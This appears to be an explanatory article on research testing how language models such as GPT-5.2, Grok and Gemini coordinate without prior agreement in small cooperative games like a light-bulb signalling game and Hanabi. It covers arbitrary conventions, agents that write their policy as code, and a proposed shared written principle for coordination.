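In one game, Gemini 3 Pro was Alice and GPT-5.2 was Bob. Gemini wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other" and that removing the wall was very safe. But it then argued that an action usually corresponds to the first option, so a lit bulb should mean "cat", and it chose to signal. GPT-5.2 took the lit bulb as a warning, called "dog" the natural reading, and did not consider quitting for half a point. Either argument would be reasonable if the player knew that its partner shared it.

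Gemini at least used its code consistently, so a copy of it could decode its signals. Several other models had no usable code. When Hayler and colleagues put them in the same position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking lit the bulb whichever animal they saw. A signal that never varies carries no information, so a Bob who guesses averages 0 points, less than the 1 point for quitting. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played safe in both roles. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they quit if they could see only the bulb.

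Hayler and colleagues next told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This could have helped, since a model that always makes the same arbitrary choice can safely use a code with itself. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, and lit the bulb for both animals. The two smaller models had removed the wall over 95 per cent of the time when they saw a dog, but now did so only about half the time. The models acted as if they had a consistent idea of the natural code when they did not.

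Rewording the game also changed how the models played, although the payoffs stayed the same. When the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", the GPT models removed the wall more often, but Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also quit more often as Alice, and even more often when the rules were in German. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini kept sending useless signals in all versions. Two copies of the same model could therefore play differently if their developers described the game in different words.

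### Nine small games

The light-bulb game is one of nine tasks that Hayler and colleagues used to separate different kinds of coordination problem.

| Task | What the players have to do |
|---|---|
| Light-bulb game | Show the animal, or risk a code |
| Ten-round version | Build a code from feedback |
| Ten rounds with hidden wiring | Build a code without knowing which button sends which signal |
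| Tiny Hanabi | Find the one best code, or take a safe 8 points |
| Tiny Hanabi with two codes | Choose between two equally good codes, or take a safe 8 points |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends through a passage with room for one |
| Payoff table | Choose a matching row and column out of eleven |
| Renumbered levers | Match levers that each player sees under different numbers |

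The tunnel is based on a real incident in which two self-driving Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each hesitated to let the other through. Yielding works well with a human driver who takes the initiative, but two identical cars can block each other if both yield.

Because of the expense, Hayler and colleagues ran the full set only with GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, each paired with a copy of itself. They counted a game as a coordination failure if it scored at or below a threshold set for that task, such as 0 in the light-bulb game. They consider both models' failure rates high in seven of the nine tasks, all except the tunnel and the renumbered levers. In the payoff table, for instance, Grok failed in 34 per cent of games and GPT-5.2 in 22 per cent. Since these players were copies of each other, pairs of different models could well do worse.

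### Agents that write their policy as a program

In the tests so far, the model reads the current situation and chooses one action at a time. Hayler and colleagues call this a text agent. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that covers both seats. The program plays without calling the model again. Developers already use this approach for robots, where calling a model before every movement would be slow.

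Each of five models wrote six programs for every task. The table compares programs playing with their own other half, with another program by the same model, and with a program by a different model. The last column shows how much players can earn without relying on a code.

| Task | Own program | Same model | Different model | Safe play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-bulb game | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 5 |
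| Ten-round version | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 50 |
| Ten rounds with hidden wiring | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 50 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 8 |
| Tiny Hanabi with two codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 8 |

The first row resembles the results of self-play training, although nobody had trained these agents on the game. A model that writes both halves of a program can easily make them fit each other. In the light-bulb game, many programs relied on the order of the words. Some put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant a cat. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant a cat. Even a program that sorted both pairs of words alphabetically would depend on the language, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

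The ten-round version shows how fixing a rule in advance can fail. A program by Grok matched the signals and levers in the order in which the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue. One by Gemini sorted them alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. The Grok program ignored the results of earlier rounds because its rule was meant to work from the start. If neither program adapts, a pair with conflicting rules like these is wrong in every round and scores −100. A program by DeepSeek instead used the signal to show whether the answer had changed since the previous round.

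Programs for the tunnel had a similar problem. One written by Claude Opus 4.5 made the player heading right wait, while one written by GPT-5.2 gave that player priority. Each rule works if both players follow it, but if the Claude program controls the player heading right and the GPT program controls the other, both wait.

### When word order helps and when it harms

Alphabetical order did solve one of the games. In Tiny Hanabi, each player holds card 1 or card 2, and the first player can reveal their card by choosing action A or action C. Action B gives a safe 8 points. In the version with two codes, either A or C can stand for card 1. The rules don't favour either code, so a player following other-play would choose B. But programs written by different models mostly matched A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.53 points.

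In the original version, the same habit was harmful. The only code that always earns 10 points uses A for card 2 and C for card 1. A first player who uses C for card 2 scores 0 if the partner holds card 1, whatever the partner does. Some programs found the best code from the payoffs, while others kept to alphabetical order. One by Claude Opus 4.5 used A for card 1 and B for card 2, which would earn 9 on average if both players followed it. Mixed pairs averaged 6.48, less than the safe 8 they could have taken.

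Hayler and colleagues built another game around this conflict. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever carries a big red arrow. Either would be a good meeting point if it alone stood out. In six attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 always wrote a program that followed the arrow, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. The wording turned an easy problem into one where players must agree on which kind of focal point to use.

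Text agents made better use of meaning in a game called Hint-Guess. Each card has a number and a letter, and both players can see both hands. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a clue. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, and the hinter holds 1A and 3C. If the hinter shows 3C, the guesser can infer that the target is 2B, because the hinter would have shown 1A if the target were 1A.

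Pairs of different models were right every time when the clue matched the target, resembled it, or identified it by exclusion, and 92 per cent of the time when they had to combine resemblance and exclusion. Across all kinds of hand, they did about as well as people, who average 75 per cent. The few failures came from overly clever reasoning. In one game, a model showed 1B to indicate the partner's 1B, but GPT-5.4 had worked out a more efficient code for the whole hand and chose 1A. Code agents did poorly because they sorted the cards and matched positions in the two lists.

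### More capable models and more reasoning

Hayler and colleagues found that the effect of more reasoning in the light-bulb game depended on the model. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because its longer reasoning more often relied on an imagined shared code. Grok 4.1 Fast scored between −0.75 and 1.20 without a clear trend. More reasoning should have helped both models if they were failing because they didn't think carefully about their partner.

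Three newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer.

| Model playing Alice | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it played. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe play far less often than the older GPT-5.2, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-14B. But Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the wall in all 20 of its games as Alice, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had relied on its code. The tests did not include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, the GPT-6 models or Gemini 4, and results changed so much between versions that it would be unwise to predict how these models would play.

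### A shared written principle

As a counterpart to shared training methods such as other-play, Hayler and colleagues propose that every developer add a short text called a coordination-friendly definition to the prompt. Their first version instructs the model to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. The model should check whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two interchangeable players could swap the roles it assigns them.

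Hayler and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four models as Alice and Bob in the light-bulb game, with five games each. The average score over all combinations was 3.3 points with the ordinary prompt and 4.3 when the prompt included examples of good coordination in three other games. With the written principle, every pair scored 5 in every game.

The next table shows how often the text agents failed in all nine tasks, with and without the principle.

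| Task | Grok without | Grok with | GPT-5.2 without | GPT-5.2 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-bulb game | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ten-round version | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Ten rounds with hidden wiring | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi with two codes | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
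| Payoff table | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Renumbered levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Failures became rarer in six tasks for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. Some of the differences are small. The tasks with several turns had only 50 games each, so a fall from 4 per cent to zero means two fewer failures.

Fewer failures did not always mean higher scores. In the ten-round version, Grok had averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 82.7. With the principle, both revealed the answer every time instead of trying to build a code, and scored 50. On the bridge, the principle made Grok fail more often, because each player waited for the other to go first, but its average score rose from about −150 to −16. The bridge had collapsed in some of the earlier games, which loses 1,000 points, while waiting loses one point per turn.

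Among code agents, the principle raised the light-bulb score between different models from −0.51 to 4.46. It also led them to choose the lever with the higher reward over the one with the arrow. But in Tiny Hanabi with two codes, their average score fell from 9.53 to 7.10. Alphabetical order had been working, but the principle gave the models reason to avoid it by ruling out all arbitrary conventions, including those that everybody happens to share as well as private codes.

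Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for a better principle. The search started with five candidates and ran for 20 rounds of changes, testing them with programs that Grok wrote for the light-bulb game and the bridge. The winning principle recommends actions that would "still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". It is about a third as long as the handwritten original and allows codes that several kinds of partner would understand. As a text agent, Grok played better with the new principle than with the original, even though the search had used only programs. Other models' programs also improved slightly when paired across models.

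The proposal is close to the kind of general idea that Treutlein and colleagues wanted designers to share. It assumes that rival developers would adopt the same text and their models would interpret it the same way. The light-bulb results support the second assumption for a very simple game.

### Hanabi without training

Language models can draw on what people have written about Hanabi, including the conventions they teach. Hayler and colleagues used a small version with three colours, three ranks, three information tokens and one life, for a maximum of 9 points. In one game, GPT-5.2 held a yellow 1, which was useless because another yellow 1 was already on the table, and a newly drawn red 1, which was ready to play. An earlier hint had pointed to the yellow 1. Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "one", expecting GPT-5.2 to play the red 1.

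GPT-5.2 reasoned that a good partner never points to useless cards, a common convention that human players call the Good Touch Principle. It concluded that both cards were playable, chose the older one, and lost the game with a score of 0. Gemini had not followed the convention, and GPT-5.2 had also assumed that the older card should come first. Neither written version of the principle improved scores in this game. All the models fell well short of the 7.7 points that self-play agents reach after training with high entropy.

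In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on the full game with two to five players. Nearly all teams were copies of one model, and each model played 40 games. All scores are partial rather than strict.

They used three kinds of prompt. The simplest described the current position. The second added a computer-generated list of what each card could still be, advice on strategy, and an instruction to estimate probabilities. The third included no such list, and the model had to keep its own notes from turn to turn, as a person would.

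Models trained to reason at length before answering scored above 13 points with the simplest prompt, while the others stayed below 10. The list and advice helped most of the reasoning models, and the best of them averaged between 15 and 18. When they had to keep their own notes, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with the second prompt, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 3.7 points lower. Much of the difficulty was therefore in remembering the literal information, which players need before they can use conventions. Ramesh and colleagues put experienced human players at about 18 to 23 points.

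The prompt also changed how a model played. With the simplest prompt, o4-mini discarded only when it had no information tokens left, but with the longer one it discarded more freely. A partner who had learned to interpret its discards under one prompt could misread them under the other.

One test mixed two models, Grok 3 mini and o4-mini. Teams of only Grok 3 mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Mixing the models did not cause the collapse that is usual among self-play agents, so the models probably did not depend much on private codes. They may have relied on literal information or on habits that both had picked up from human writing. But the test covered only one pair of models, and their modest scores had less room to fall than a trained agent's score of 24. The models date from 2025, and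 there appears to be no published test of newer ones on the full game.

Training can still improve a model's score substantially. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 6,000 positions from games by o3, with a rating for every possible move. Its score with the second prompt rose from about 4.8 to 12.3, within roughly 3 points of o4-mini. In a separate experiment, they trained it to imitate games by o3 and Grok 3 mini, and it learned to point out 1s early and to play the 1s that a partner pointed out. If several developers trained on the same games, their models might acquire compatible habits, but the researchers tested each trained model only in teams with copies of itself.
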